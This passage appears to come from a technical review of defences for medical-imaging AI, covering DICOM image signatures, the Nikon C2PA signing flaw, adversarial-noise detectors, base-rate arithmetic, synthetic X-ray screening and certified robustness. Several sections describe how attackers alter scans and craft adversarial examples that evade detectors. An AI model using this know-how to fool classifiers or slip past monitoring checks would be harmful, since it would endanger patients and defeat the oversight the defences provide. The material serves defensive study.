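that is, the remainder after dividing *m*ᵈ by *n*. Anyone with the public key can compute *s*ᵉ mod *n*, which gives back *m*. The verifying software compares this with a hash it has computed itself from the file. If the two differ, either somebody has changed a covered element or the signature came from a different key. Finding *d* from the public key would require splitting *n* into its prime factors, and nobody has shown a practical way to do that for numbers of the recommended size.

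The file also contains a certificate, a signed statement that links the public key to a particular device or manufacturer, because the key alone doesn't show whose it is. Under DICOM (2026), each site decides how to issue and check certificates, so a hospital can issue its own or pay an outside authority.

The signature also has a date, but it comes from the scanner's own clock, which someone could set wrongly. To get a trusted timestamp instead, the scanner sends a hash of the signature to an outside service, which adds the time and signs the result. If a thief copies the scanner's key on 10 June, they can sign a forgery and date it to May, so without trusted timestamps every image the scanner ever signed becomes doubtful. But the hospital can still rely on signatures that the service stamped before 10 June. The standard makes these timestamps optional.

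Two of the DICOM standard's signature profiles, or sets of rules for signing, matter most here. The creator profile is for the device that makes the image. Its signature must cover at least the pixels, any drawings or notes on top of them, details of the equipment, and the identifiers of the image and the examination (DICOM, 2024). Service or installation engineers typically put the signing key on the device. The authorisation profile is for the technician or doctor who approves an image, and the system identifies that person by a login or a smart card. This signature makes it possible to check that the pixels are the ones the person saw when approving them (DICOM, 2026).

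The difference matters if an intruder alters a scan on its way from the scanner to the radiologist. The creator signature will no longer match the image. But the radiologist, who has seen only the altered scan, may approve it, and the authorisation signature will then match the altered scan. In a later dispute, that signature would be valuable evidence of what the radiologist saw, but not of what the scanner recorded.

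The minimum list for the creator profile doesn't include the patient's name or number. A clerk can therefore correct a misspelt name without breaking the signature, but somebody could also put another patient's name on a scan and leave the signature intact. The hospital can prevent this by having the scanner sign the name as well, which the standard allows. The authorisation signature has to cover whatever the approver could verify on the screen, which would normally include the name.

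### Old hash functions and optional rules

The 2026 edition of the standard still lets devices sign with MD5 or SHA-1, although it notes that MD5's inventors advise against using it. Researchers have produced pairs of different files with the same hash under both algorithms. This is little help to an intruder who wants to alter an image that a scanner has already signed, because matching the hash of an existing file is much harder. But someone who controls what gets signed could exploit it. A dishonest clinic could prepare a harmless image and a fraudulent one with the same hash, have the first signed, and submit the second with the first one's signature.

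Software that verifies signatures must accept all the permitted hash functions, so a hospital needs its own rule to refuse the weak ones. In *Cryptography Update for Digital Signature and Media Storage Security*, a draft from the standards committee's security group, Zhang, Ge and colleagues propose signature profiles that drop SHA-1 and add newer methods. They also want to replace the 1993 certificate format, which most certificate authorities and software no longer support. A hospital following the current rules exactly might therefore struggle to get a suitable certificate. The draft was still a proposal in March 2026 and left open whether new products must be able to check old signatures.

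Better algorithms will make little difference if nobody uses them, and the standard doesn't require anyone to. A device that supports the creator profile may sign every image but doesn't have to. The rules in DICOM (2026) call for receiving software to check signatures "wherever possible", but they apply only to products whose makers say they follow them.

### Checking a tampered scan

Suppose a CT scanner takes 300 slices of a patient's chest and stores each slice as a separate file with its own creator signature. An intruder adds a nodule across ten slices while the scan is on its way to the PACS. The PACS computes a hash of each slice and compares it with the hash inside that slice's signature. The hashes differ for the ten altered slices and match for the other 290, so the PACS holds the scan back. If the scanner still has its own copy, a technician can compare the two copies and find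 the added nodule within minutes.

An intruder who knows about the check can try to get round it by deleting the signatures. This works if the PACS accepts unsigned files, so the hospital has to set it to require a signature on every file from this scanner. The intruder could instead sign the altered slices with a new key. Those signatures would be mathematically valid, but the hospital would not recognise the certificate.

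Removing slices is harder to detect because each slice has its own signature. The remaining slices all pass, and only counting them reveals the gap. An intruder might also substitute an older signed scan of the same patient from before the cancer appeared. Its signatures are all genuine, but they cover the earlier examination's identifier, so software that compares identifiers with today's order will catch the swap.

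If only the PACS verifies a scan's signature, and only on arrival, nobody will notice if the scan is later altered in the archive or on its way to the classifier. Mirsky and colleagues advised hospitals to make sure the radiologists' viewing software verifies signatures too. The classifier should do the same just before it reads the image.

Signatures would also defeat a kind of blackmail that Mirsky and colleagues described, in which an attacker alters a few scans and demands money to reveal which ones. A hospital with signed scans can check every file overnight and get a list of the altered ones. Without signatures, it might have to review its whole archive or repeat examinations.

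### The Nikon case

Hospitals have little experience with signed images, so the best precedent comes from photography. C2PA, a coalition of technology and media companies, publishes a standard for attaching signed information about a picture's origin and editing history. *Content Credentials* (2025), from the US National Security Agency and its Australian, Canadian and British counterparts, recommends the approach but warns that this information, which consists of the signer's claims, cannot show whether a picture is "true".

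Nikon introduced C2PA signing for its Z6 III camera in August 2025, mainly for news organisations and other users who need trustworthy pictures. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) reports that within about a week the photographer Adam Horshack found a fault in the multiple-exposure mode. He used it to make the camera sign a picture from another camera that had no certificate, and later an AI-generated picture of a pug flying an aeroplane.

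Nikon suspended the service and then revoked all the certificates it had issued. This invalidated the signatures on genuine photographs as well as the one on the pug image. A trusted timestamp would not have kept the genuine photographs' signatures valid, because the fault had existed from the start. Cameras that already had a certificate could keep signing until their owners next connected them to Nikon's online service.

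The revocation had less effect than it should have. The available checking tools could look up whether a certificate was still valid but didn't do so by default, so they kept accepting the pug image. When Horshack turned the lookup on, the tools rejected his forgeries. heise online's *Lessons learnt from the C2PA debacle* reported that other checking sites still accepted them. Nikon does not appear to have announced that the service is back.

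Horshack got a genuine camera to sign the wrong picture with its own key, so he didn't need to steal the key, and the cryptography worked as designed. A CT scanner could have the same weakness, since an ordinary PC, typically running Windows, controls it and sends out the images. Malware on that PC could alter a scan just before signing. Storing the key in a chip that never releases it would prevent a thief from copying it, but the malware could still use the chip to sign the altered scan.

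A hospital that relies on signatures therefore needs a plan for when a scanner model turns out to have such a fault. Someone must revoke the certificate of every affected scanner, and all the software that verifies signatures must check for revoked certificates. The hospital must also decide how to treat thousands of genuine scans whose signatures can no longer be trusted, since it can't ask the patients to come back for new ones.

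The problem goes beyond one manufacturer. In *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026) analysed the C2PA specifications and several programs that check signatures. They found that approved programs accepted certificates known to be compromised and gave inconsistent results. The specifications also let signers leave part of a file out of the signature, which made undetectable changes possible. Some of the fixes they proposed now appear in Google's Pixel 10 Pro and a later version of the standard. These findings don't establish that DICOM signatures have the same faults, since the two systems differ. But DICOM signatures also cover only selected elements and use the same kind of timestamp, and they have been used far less, so there has been less chance to discover mistakes.

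### False scenes

Even a perfect signing device will sign a picture of a false scene, as Finlayson and colleagues recognised when they proposed hashing images at capture. InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026) describes an iPhone 18 Pro mode that signs pixel data at the sensor, leaving very little opportunity to tamper with the data before it is signed. Developers raised the same objection, pointing out that a user could still photograph a screen.

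According to Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution*, the company's cameras can check that a subject has depth, so a photo of a screen should fail. In a skin clinic, this would make it harder to photograph a melanoma from a textbook and submit it as the patient's. The check would not detect a patch stuck next to a real mole, or a mole darkened with a pen.

False scenes are less of a worry with CT, because faking a lung nodule in front of the scanner would require a physical object in or on the patient. The danger is closer to what Nikon experienced, an attack on the software between the detector and the signature.

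### Files that lose their signatures

Much of the trouble with signatures comes from legitimate work on images, such as compression. Compression that discards detail breaks a signature, and even lossless compression can break one. Zhang and colleagues note that some formats allow software to divide the compressed data into different chunks, which can invalidate the signature if the scanner signed the compressed data. A scanner can avoid this by signing the uncompressed pixels.

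Under the standard, software that makes a harmless change to an image's format before passing it on should remove any signature that may have become invalid, then add a new one for the elements it verified on arrival. This keeps the file signed, but the recipient must trust the PACS as well as the scanner. If the PACS belongs to a provider suspected of fraud, its signature gives an insurer little assurance. As with a cropped photograph, the insurer would need to see the original file.

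Removing patients' identities breaks the scanner's signature more thoroughly, because it changes both the header and the pixels. *Toward AI-Ready Medical Imaging Data* describes how researchers delete names from the header and obscure the face in head scans, since software could otherwise reconstruct it. Someone who trains a model on these scans can't use the scanner's signature to rule out tampering. The hospital could check that signature before removing the identifying details, then sign the new file itself, which would at least show who prepared it.

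Some images never have a DICOM signature. Certain endoscopes, for example, export only ordinary JPEGs. Patients bring discs from other hospitals, and archives contain decades of unsigned scans that doctors need for comparison. Refusing every unsigned file would harm patients, so a hospital has to accept some, and an intruder can try to pass off a forgery as one of them.

The NSA and its partners advise people not to distrust a photograph on the internet just because it lacks signed information. Signing is voluntary, and a photographer may have good reasons to stay anonymous. A hospital can be stricter because it knows its own scanners. It can reject an unsigned image from a scanner that always signs, and still accept images from an old disc but display a warning with them. An insurer could also require signed photographs from clinics that have suitable cameras.

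### Watermarks and sensor noise

A watermark is a signal hidden in an image's pixels. Any later edit damages a fragile watermark, and the damaged area shows where the edit was. This helps when a radiologist needs to know which part of a scan to distrust, because a signature can only show that something in the covered data has changed.

Another kind of watermark is robust, meaning it survives compression or copying. The 2026 X-ray study recommended invisible watermarks containing ownership or identity data. The NSA and its partners favour robust watermarks as a backup for signed information, which anyone can delete from a file. A program can use the watermark, or a stored fingerprint that still matches after small changes, to find the original record. However, a robust watermark is poor evidence that an image is unedited, because it is designed to survive editing.

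Unlike digital signatures, watermarks alter the image. Mirsky and colleagues found no medical device that used them and suspected that one reason was that the added noise might interfere with diagnosis. A manufacturer would have to show that watermarking doesn't change how radiologists or classifiers read images.

Sensor-noise checks require no preparation at the time of capture, so an investigator could use them on old photographs that nobody signed. The pixels of a camera's sensor differ slightly in sensitivity, which leaves a faint pattern in every picture the camera takes. If somebody pastes in material from elsewhere, the pattern is missing or wrong in that area. The pattern could also help show that a clinic's photograph came from a camera the clinic doesn't own.

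Detecting forgeries from noise patterns works much less well on CT. Mirsky and colleagues tried one such method on their altered scans, and it failed without further adaptation. A CT scanner calculates each slice from many measurements around the body instead of taking a picture directly, and this calculation changes the noise pattern. They had also added noise to their forgeries to match the surroundings. Other methods look for traces of compression, which doesn't help with these scans because they are usually uncompressed.

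These checks produce a probability, so the earlier arithmetic about rare fakes also applies to them. Unless a check was extremely accurate, running it on every scan would cause many false alarms. The checks are more useful when there is another reason for suspicion, such as a biopsy that finds healthy tissue where the scan showed an obvious tumour.

### Adoption in hospitals

Little evidence suggests that hospitals have started to sign images routinely. *Cybersecurity Challenges for PACS and Medical Imaging* (2020) found that many known protections for medical imaging were not in common use. It called for practical guidelines and research on how to distribute keys and deploy signatures across PACS. MedCrypt's *Why Secure DICOM is Poorly Accepted* describes support for DICOM's security features among manufacturers and hospitals as "surprisingly limited". MedCrypt has an interest in saying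 so because it sells security to device makers, but independent researchers reached a similar conclusion.

Distributing keys is probably the hardest part. A large hospital has scanners from several manufacturers, some of them 15 years old, and each would need a key, a certificate and somebody to renew both. If a certificate expires over a weekend and the PACS then rejects scans from the emergency department, the signatures will have caused more harm than any known attacker has. A sensible hospital would first record failed checks without blocking any files, then start rejecting files once it knows how many legitimate ones fail.

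A hospital could turn on encryption sooner, since not every device in the chain has to support it. Two machines that support TLS can use it today, and the hospital can put older scanners on a separate part of the network until it replaces them.

Skin clinics may soon have phones or cameras that sign photographs at the sensor, before hospitals have CT scanners that sign their images. But these signing functions are designed for news and social media. Apple's also sends the picture to the company's cloud servers for processing, so a clinic would have to ensure that using it complied with its patient privacy duties.

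Hospitals have some leverage when they buy equipment. Manufacturers publish a conformance statement for each product, and the template in DICOM (2026) includes a section on signature profiles, which they may mark "N/A" if the product supports none. DICOM (2022) also required them to declare when a product preserves, verifies or replaces signatures. A hospital can therefore find out before buying a PACS whether it would check a scanner's signature or discard it without warning, and can make checking a condition of the purchase.

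## Screening inputs before the model reads them

A hospital whose scanners can't sign their images can still inspect each image before the classifier reads it. This screening needs no new scanners or agreement with other institutions, so a vendor can add it to an existing product. Some checks look for files that are obviously wrong, and others are designed to detect adversarial noise that no radiologist could see.

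### Simple checks

The check that takes the least computation is whether software can open the file. This catches damaged files and files that aren't images. The system should report each failure, because a scan dropped from the queue without notice may belong to a sick patient.

A program can also compare the header with the doctor's order and with the rest of the file. If the doctor ordered a chest CT, the header shouldn't describe a knee, and the slices should be evenly spaced. This catches mix-ups and careless substitutions, but it can miss an intruder who changes only the pixels, because the header stays the same.

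The pixel values should be plausible. On a CT scan, air has a value of about −1,000 and water 0, so a scan in which the air around the patient measures 0 has probably gone through a faulty conversion. A range check also catches blank images but not adversarial noise, which stays well within the normal range.

Finlayson and colleagues suggested comparing a new scan with the patient's earlier images. This can catch a scan of somebody else, but not on a first visit. Surgery or a large change in weight could also set off a false alarm.

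Another check is whether the image resembles the model's training data. A pneumothorax classifier will return a score for an X-ray of a foot or a photograph of a cat unless something stops the image first. In *From Augmentation to Synthetic Evidence*, Shahriyar, Sehili and colleagues (2026) used MedGemma, a Google model that reads medical images and text, to judge whether incoming files were usable chest X-rays. They included 60 inputs that were not X-rays, such as uniform images and random noise. MedGemma rejected all 60 with one set of instructions but accepted five with another. A simple rule against almost uniform images stopped those five.

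The same check also rejected many real X-rays. MedGemma passed 83.1% of those taken from back to front, the usual method for patients who can stand, but only 47.5% of those taken from front to back, the method radiographers often use at the bedside. A hospital that did not run its classifier on rejected images would lose the classifier's help with many of its sickest patients.

Like signatures, checks on the file miss any tampering that happened before the file existed. *Universal and transferable attacks on pathology foundation models using microscopic perturbations*, a study of software that analyses tissue samples, points out that someone could tamper with the physical slide before the scanner digitises it.

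### Easy to make and easy to detect

Ma, Niu and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems*, looked for traces that adversarial noise leaves inside the classifier. They used the same three tasks as Finlayson and colleagues (retinal photographs, chest X-rays and photographs of moles) and the same network, ResNet-50. They attacked it with four standard white-box methods. One alters the image in a single step, and the other three refine the alteration over 20 or 40 steps.

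When each pixel could change by at most one grey level out of 256, the three slower methods reduced the classifiers' accuracy to below 0.5% on every task. The single-step method was weaker and left the mole classifier with 30% accuracy. On ordinary photographs, attackers often need to change pixels by more than eight grey levels.

A detector can find such small changes by examining what the network computes between the image and the score. The network processes an image in layers, and each layer turns the output of the previous one into a new list of numbers, called features. Near the end of this network, an X-ray has become a list of 128 features, or a point in a space with 128 dimensions. X-rays with a pneumothorax tend to gather in one region and healthy ones in another. An attacked image of a healthy chest has to end up on the "pneumothorax" side, but it may land where genuine images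 rarely do.

One of the detectors measured how crowded the image's neighbourhood was. If *z*(*x*) is the list of features for image *x*, and *X* is the set of training images with the label that the classifier has just given to *x*, the usual formula for this kernel density is

*K*(*x*) = average over *x*′ in *X* of exp(−‖*z*(*x*) − *z*(*x*′)‖² / *σ*²),

where *σ* sets how far away a neighbour still counts. With *σ* = 1, a neighbour at distance 1 contributes 0.37 and one at distance 3 contributes about 0.0001, so an isolated image gets a score close to zero. Another detector, local intrinsic dimensionality, used the pattern of distances from an image to its nearest neighbours, in every layer. Two more worked directly on the features, either raw or in a simplified form. In each case Ma and colleagues trained a small classifier on clean and attacked examples to tell the two apart.

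They then tested the detectors on images they had held back, at most 2,129 from the retinal collection, 1,677 X-rays and 107 mole photographs. The table gives each detector's AUROC for telling attacked images from clean ones. Each range covers the four attacks.

| Detector | Retina | Chest X-ray | Mole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel density | 1.00 | 0.99–1.00 | 1.00 |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | 0.94–1.00 | 0.78–0.97 | 0.65–0.96 |
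| Raw features | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99–1.00 |
| Simplified features | 0.99–1.00 | 0.88–0.99 | 0.87–0.95 |

On ordinary photographs, detectors of this kind often scored below 0.80 against some of the same attacks. Ma and colleagues attributed the difference to the simpler features a network needs from a medical image. A small disturbance is easier to detect among the features of an X-ray than in a photograph of a cat, which activates a large part of the network. Maps of the regions that most influenced the answer were consistent with this explanation. On the cat photograph, the attack moved the most influential region from the ear to the face, which is still part of the cat. On medical images, it moved that region from the diseased area to areas unrelated to the diagnosis.

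They said the same mismatch made the attacks easy. ResNet-50 was designed to sort photographs into a thousand categories, and using such a large network for a two-way choice makes its answers change abruptly when the input changes slightly.

Detectors trained on only one attack also recognised the other three perfectly. This is less impressive because the researchers made the training and test attacks from the same images. Still, the overall result was encouraging, since a hospital could apparently keep its vulnerable classifier and add a simple detector.

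### Attackers who know about the detector

All four attacks were designed to change the classifier's answer, but not to avoid looking unusual inside the network. Ma and colleagues expected that subtler attacks might fool both the classifier and the detector.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) re-examined ten proposed detectors and found that adversarial examples need not have the properties the detectors' designers thought they all shared. Many of the detectors failed even when the attacker knew nothing about the defence.

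In *Adversarial Medical Image with Hierarchical Feature Hiding*, Yao, He and colleagues (2023) tested up to six detectors, including kernel density and local intrinsic dimensionality, on retinal photographs, chest X-rays and brain CT scans. Most detectors scored close to 1.00 against ordinary attacks. Against attacks designed to leave less of a trace, most fell below 0.80 and some fell almost to 0. A score near 0 means the detector rated nearly every attacked image as more normal than the clean ones. The stealthier attacks still changed the classifier's answer in at least 85% of cases, without changing any pixel by more than about one grey level.

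The attacker in this test knew the classifier's parameters but not which detector was in use, so keeping the detector secret would not have helped. Yao and colleagues also tried an attacker who knew only the type of network. That attacker still got past most of the detectors, but used substitute models built from the target's own training data, which an outsider might not have.

The features of medical images proved easier to manipulate than those of photographs, which made careless attacks easier to detect but gave careful attackers more ways to avoid detection. *The Security of Deep Learning Defences for Medical Imaging* (2022) warns the medical imaging community that such defences "provide no security", because their designers assumed attackers would ignore them. This warning seems too strong for a hospital worried about an amateur with a standard attack tool, but it fairly describes what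 the tests had shown about competent attackers.

### Why detection is nearly as hard as classification

Researchers turned to detection partly because it seemed easier to recognize that something is wrong with an image than to diagnose it correctly anyway. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that the difference in difficulty is smaller than it seems.

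Suppose a classifier with a detector handles a clean image *x* perfectly up to distance *ε*. In other words, it labels *x* correctly, and it either rejects or correctly labels every altered version of *x* within that distance. Now somebody hands over an altered image *y* that lies within *ε*/2 of *x*, and the detector rejects it. A classifier without the option of rejecting can still find the right label:

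1. Search all images within *ε*/2 of *y* for one that the detector accepts. There must be at least one, because *x* itself is that close.
2. Give *y* the label of the accepted image. That image is within *ε*/2 of *y*, and *y* is within *ε*/2 of *x*, so it is within *ε* of *x*, and the detector's promise guarantees that its label is correct.

A detector that is reliable up to *ε* therefore yields a classifier that is reliable up to *ε*/2. The same relationship holds for error-correcting codes, where a code that can detect two errors can correct one. The search in the first step would take far too long for anyone to build a useful classifier this way. But a lack of computing time has not so far been what limited robust classifiers, and Tramèr argues that a claim of excellent detection should surprise us as much as a claim of excellent classification at half the distance.

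By that standard, the claims made for most published detectors were too strong. Tramèr examined 14 of them, all tested on handwritten digits or ordinary photographs, and the results reported for 12 implied a classifier far better than any that existed. One detector was reported to reach 75% accuracy against changes of a certain size, when the best classifier reached 30% against changes half as large. Kernel density and local intrinsic dimensionality, the two established methods that Ma and colleagues borrowed, were both among the 12.

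The theorem doesn't prove that any particular detector fails, because the detector's designers might have made a breakthrough without realizing it. More likely, they tested a few fixed attacks and assumed the result held for all of them. The theorem also doesn't cover adversarial patches, because patch size doesn't behave like a distance in the way the proof requires.

### Detectors from 2026

Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska (2026), in *Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks*, propose a detector that needs no training. It adds a little random noise to the incoming image and runs the classifier again. A clean image's score hardly changes, but an attacked image's score tends to move back towards its value before the attack, because random noise disturbs the attacker's chosen pattern more than it disturbs the anatomy. The detector repeats this eight times,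 takes the median, and flags the image if the score has moved by more than twice the standard deviation seen on clean images.

The researchers tested it on chest X-rays, brain MRI scans and retinal photographs, with three networks and four attacks. On average it caught 94.8% of the attacked images and wrongly flagged 3.0% of the clean ones. Those averages leave out attacks that failed to change the classifier's answer. With those included, the detection rate for one of the X-ray models was 86.1%. A failed attack doesn't harm the patient, but an investigator would want to know about it.

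Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska write that nobody can craft an adaptive attack against their method, but they report no attempt to do so, and Tramèr's argument gives a reason to doubt the claim. One of their X-ray classifiers was 94% accurate, and against one of the stronger attacks the detector missed 0.7% of attacked images and wrongly flagged 2.9% of clean ones. Adding up the classifier's and detector's errors leaves at least 90% of images handled correctly. If that held for every possible change of up to 1% of the brightness range, it would imply that a classifier could be 90% accurate against every change of up to 0.5%. Ma and colleagues' X-ray classifier, a similar network with no special protection, was 0% accurate against smaller changes than that.

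Researchers working on ordinary photographs now test against informed attackers more often. *USAD* (2026) gives the attacker full access to the classifier and the detector. *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (2026) and *GraphRectify* (2026) include attacks that account for the detector. *GraphRectify* also addresses a problem that hospitals would share. A detector that uses a network's internal features may no longer work after a vendor updates the classifier.

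*Privacy-aware adversarial defense with explainable AI for adversarial robustness in AI model* tested detectors on census records instead of scans. An informed attacker reduced one detector's AUROC from 0.91 to 0.79 and a simpler version's from 0.78 to 0.55, barely better than guessing. The researchers report that further checks restored detection. A hospital can reasonably ask a vendor for results against informed attackers and, if there are none, assume the detector protects only against unsophisticated ones.

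### Ten attacks in a million scans

Even a detector that no attacker can evade will raise mostly false alarms if attacks are rare, just as radiologists do when they look for rare fakes. Suppose a hospital group takes 1,000,000 scans a year and somebody attacks ten of them. A detector that catches 98% of attacks and wrongly flags 2% of clean scans will catch about ten attacks and raise about 20,000 false alarms.

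If *r* is the share of scans that somebody has attacked, *s* the detection rate and *φ* the false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are real is

*sr* / (*sr* + *φ*(1 − *r*)).

Here, about one in 2,000 alarms would be real. Raising the detection rate to 100% would hardly change that share. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 100,000.

The test sets in these studies are too small to confirm such a rate. If a detector raises no false alarms on 2,000 clean images, roughly the number of retinal photographs that Ma and colleagues held back, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 0.15% (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval), or 1,500 false alarms in a million scans. With 107 mole photographs, the upper limit is nearly 3%.

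The same detector is much more useful where attacks are common. If an insurer checks photographs from clinics it already suspects, and 100 of 10,000 photographs carry adversarial noise, the detector catches 98 and wrongly flags 198, so about a third of the alarms are real. That is accurate enough for an audit team to use until the clinics learn what the detector looks for.

### What to do with a flagged scan

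At five minutes each, 20,000 false alarms would take one person nearly a year of full-time work, so it makes sense for a hospital to have software handle most of them. The software can compare the flagged image with the copy in the PACS, and with the original if the scanner still has it. If the image is signed, the software can check the signature instead. A difference between copies is much stronger evidence of tampering than a detector's score.

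If the copies match, the scan can go to a radiologist without the classifier's score. The radiologist can still see the disease, so the patient loses only the benefit of the software, such as an earlier place in the queue. Holding such scans back would be worse, because it would delay care for thousands of patients whose scans were fine and give an intruder who only wants to disrupt the hospital an easy way to do it.

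In some eye clinics, software may read the photographs before any doctor sees them. If one looks suspicious, the staff can quickly and harmlessly take another. Repeating a CT scan exposes the patient to more radiation, so a weak suspicion wouldn't justify it. An insurer may be unable to get another image, because the surgeon may have removed the mole before the claim arrives.

The hospital should also keep the exact file that set off the alarm, with the detector's score and the time. One alarm means very little, but the hospital should investigate if a clinic that normally sets off two a week sets off forty. The cause may be a new camera rather than an attack.

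### Generated X-rays that pass every check

Shahriyar and colleagues studied a related problem, in which someone submits an AI-generated X-ray to a research collection as a record of a real examination. Besides MedGemma's quality check, they built an origin check that scored how synthetic each image looked. They compared the score with those of 3,000 genuine X-rays from a large American collection, and calculated

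*p* = (1 + number of genuine X-rays with an equal or higher score) / 3,001.

They flagged an image if *p* was 0.05 or less. This should flag about 5% of genuine X-rays, if the new ones come from the same kind of source as the 3,000.

The check worked as intended on genuine X-rays from the same collection, flagging 110 of 2,297 (4.8%). It also flagged all 1,000 test images from a generator it had learned from, and 4,677 of 5,000 from one it hadn't. But 152 of those 5,000 passed both the origin check and the quality check. Together, the two checks rejected 662 of the 2,297 genuine X-rays (28.8%).

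The results got much worse when the source changed. The same threshold falsely flagged 568 of 957 genuine X-rays from Indiana University (59.4%). Ordinary JPEG compression at a moderate setting raised the false-alarm rate on the original collection to 82%. Recalibrating for compressed images lowered it to 6.5%, but then the check caught only 49% of the images from the unfamiliar generator. So the 2% figure in the example above might not hold with a new scanner or different compression settings.

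The researchers also let a submitter use another AI model, Qwen, to choose the 20 most promising images out of 1,000. More of the chosen images passed the quality check (17 instead of 8 for the unfamiliar generator), but no more passed both checks. However, the submitter got no feedback from either check, and 20 images are a small sample.

None of the 152 images that passed came from a real examination. A better classifier might catch some of them, but pixels alone can't establish that an examination took place. A generated X-ray that is harmless when labeled as synthetic training data becomes false evidence when someone submits it as a patient's scan. Shahriyar and colleagues therefore recommend recording separately whether an image looks usable, whether it looks synthetic, and whether a trusted source confirms the examination.

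The researchers tried this in a small demonstration with eight X-rays. A registry that required confirmation rejected every unsupported claim that an image came from a real examination, without checking the pixels. It accepted all four confirmed examinations, as well as generated images that the submitter had declared as generated. When the researchers added the two pixel checks, it accepted only two of the four confirmed examinations.

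## Certified robustness for medical images

Screening is meant to keep altered images from reaching the classifier. Developers can also change the classifier itself so that small alterations don't affect its answers. They usually do this by training it on attacked images, which often helps but doesn't guarantee that it will resist untested attacks. Certified robustness provides a proof that the classifier's answer won't change, but only for alterations below a stated size.

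### Training on attacked images

In adversarial training, the developer attacks the model while it is still learning. For each training image *x* with correct label *y*, software looks for the change *δ* that causes the largest error without moving any pixel by more than *ε*. It then adjusts the model's parameters *θ* to reduce that error. The developer is trying to find

min over *θ* of the average of [ max over |*δ*| ≤ *ε* of *L*(*θ*, *x* + *δ*, *y*) ],

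where *L* measures how wrong the model's answer is and the average runs over all the training images.

In *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) trained ordinary and robust versions of the same network on five collections from MedMNIST, a set of small, standardised medical images. They tested both versions with AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, which could change each pixel by up to four grey levels out of 256. The ordinary models' accuracy fell to 0.04% or less, while the robust models' accuracy was between 57% and 74%, depending on the collection.

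The robust models were less accurate on unaltered images, by between 2 and 12 percentage points across the five collections. Accuracy averaged over the classes fell from 88.55% to 76.08% on slides showing nine types of tissue, and from 82.90% to 72.60% on cross-sectional scans of the retina. *Robust Training with Data Augmentation for Medical Imaging Classification* (2025) also describes such a loss as typical.

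Another experiment by Mouton and colleagues helps to explain the loss. They altered each training image slightly so that an ordinary model gave a randomly chosen wrong answer, then labelled the image with that answer. To a doctor, the new collection would look like the old one with the labels scrambled. Yet a fresh model trained on it scored 59.24% on unaltered tissue images, where guessing would give 11%, and 81.62% on unaltered chest X-rays with or without pneumonia, where guessing would give 50%. The model could only have learned from the faint patterns that the attack had added. Those patterns evidently occur in real images too and carry information about the diagnosis, so a model trained to ignore them loses useful clues.

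The robust model also loses some clues that stop working when the images change. On test images with blur, noise, compression and similar faults, it scored 45.78% on tissue against the ordinary model's 24.89%, and 60.90% on retinal scans against 27.72%. A hospital with varied equipment might want that benefit even if nobody attacks it. But Mouton and colleagues had not trained the ordinary models on blurred or compressed images, a simpler remedy that might have narrowed the gap. Their images were also only 32 pixels wide.

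Adversarial training can protect a model with a smaller loss of accuracy on unaltered images. In *SafeMed-R1*, Pramana, Ray and colleagues (2025) trained a model to answer written questions about medical images, using a benchmark of 88,995 questions. Ordinary training gave 95.43% accuracy on unaltered images and 26.07% under attack, while adversarial training gave 92.77% and 82.27%. Before any medical training, the model had scored 78% on unaltered images and 59.5% under attack, so ordinary medical training greatly improved its accuracy on unaltered images but also made it much easier to fool.

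These figures can replace the invented numbers in the earlier inequality. Pramana and colleagues' robust model makes fewer mistakes overall if more than about one image in 22 is attacked. For the tissue slides, the share would have to be at least one in seven, even if the robust model reached 74% accuracy under attack, the best result on any of the five collections. An insurer checking suspect clinics is still more likely than a hospital to see shares that high.

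Larger attacks are harder to withstand. *SORA* (2026) presents a fast form of adversarial training. It reports 84.88% accuracy on unaltered tissue slides from MedMNIST, but only 35.54% when AutoAttack could change each pixel by up to eight grey levels.

All these results depend on which attack the researchers chose. A weak attack can make a vulnerable model look robust. In *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness and Clinical Safety of Quantized Hierarchical Transformers*, two malaria classifiers with no special defence resisted a single-step attack but fell to 0% accuracy under one that refined its changes over many steps. Pramana and colleagues used only one type of attack and applied it only to the images. Another attack may still defeat their model, and no number of failed attempts can rule that out.

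### A majority vote among noisy copies

Randomised smoothing guarantees that changes to an image below a certain size will not alter the answer. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) show how to apply it to any classifier. Software makes many copies of the incoming image, adds different random noise to each, runs the classifier on all of them and returns the most common answer. The guarantee applies to this majority answer, not to the original classifier's answer on a single image.

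The size of a change *δ* is its length, ‖*δ*‖, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixel values. The majority answer stays the same for every change shorter than

*R* = (*σ*/2)(Φ⁻¹(*p*_A) − Φ⁻¹(*p*_B)).

*σ* is the standard deviation of the noise, *p*_A is the probability that the classifier gives its most common answer on a noisy copy, and *p*_B is the probability of the runner-up. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into the point on the standard normal curve with that probability to its left, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0, Φ⁻¹(0.95) is 1.645 and Φ⁻¹(0.05) is −1.645. The radius *R* therefore increases with *σ* and *p*_A and decreases as *p*_B rises.

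The noisy copies of an image form a cloud around it. If an attacker changes the image slightly, the cloud moves with it, but the old and new clouds still largely overlap. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) gives the same intuition, that a small shift cannot change a distribution much. The vote depends on the whole cloud, even if the classifier behaves very strangely at particular points.

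To turn this into a proof, suppose there are two possible answers and the classifier says "healthy" on 95% of the copies. Nobody knows where the other 5% lie. The worst case is that they all lie at the far end of the cloud, in exactly the direction of the attacker's shift, because the moving cloud then enters the "diseased" region fastest. The boundary between the two answers is then a flat surface at right angles to the shift, and the "healthy" share after the shift is

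Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.95) − ‖*δ*‖/*σ*).

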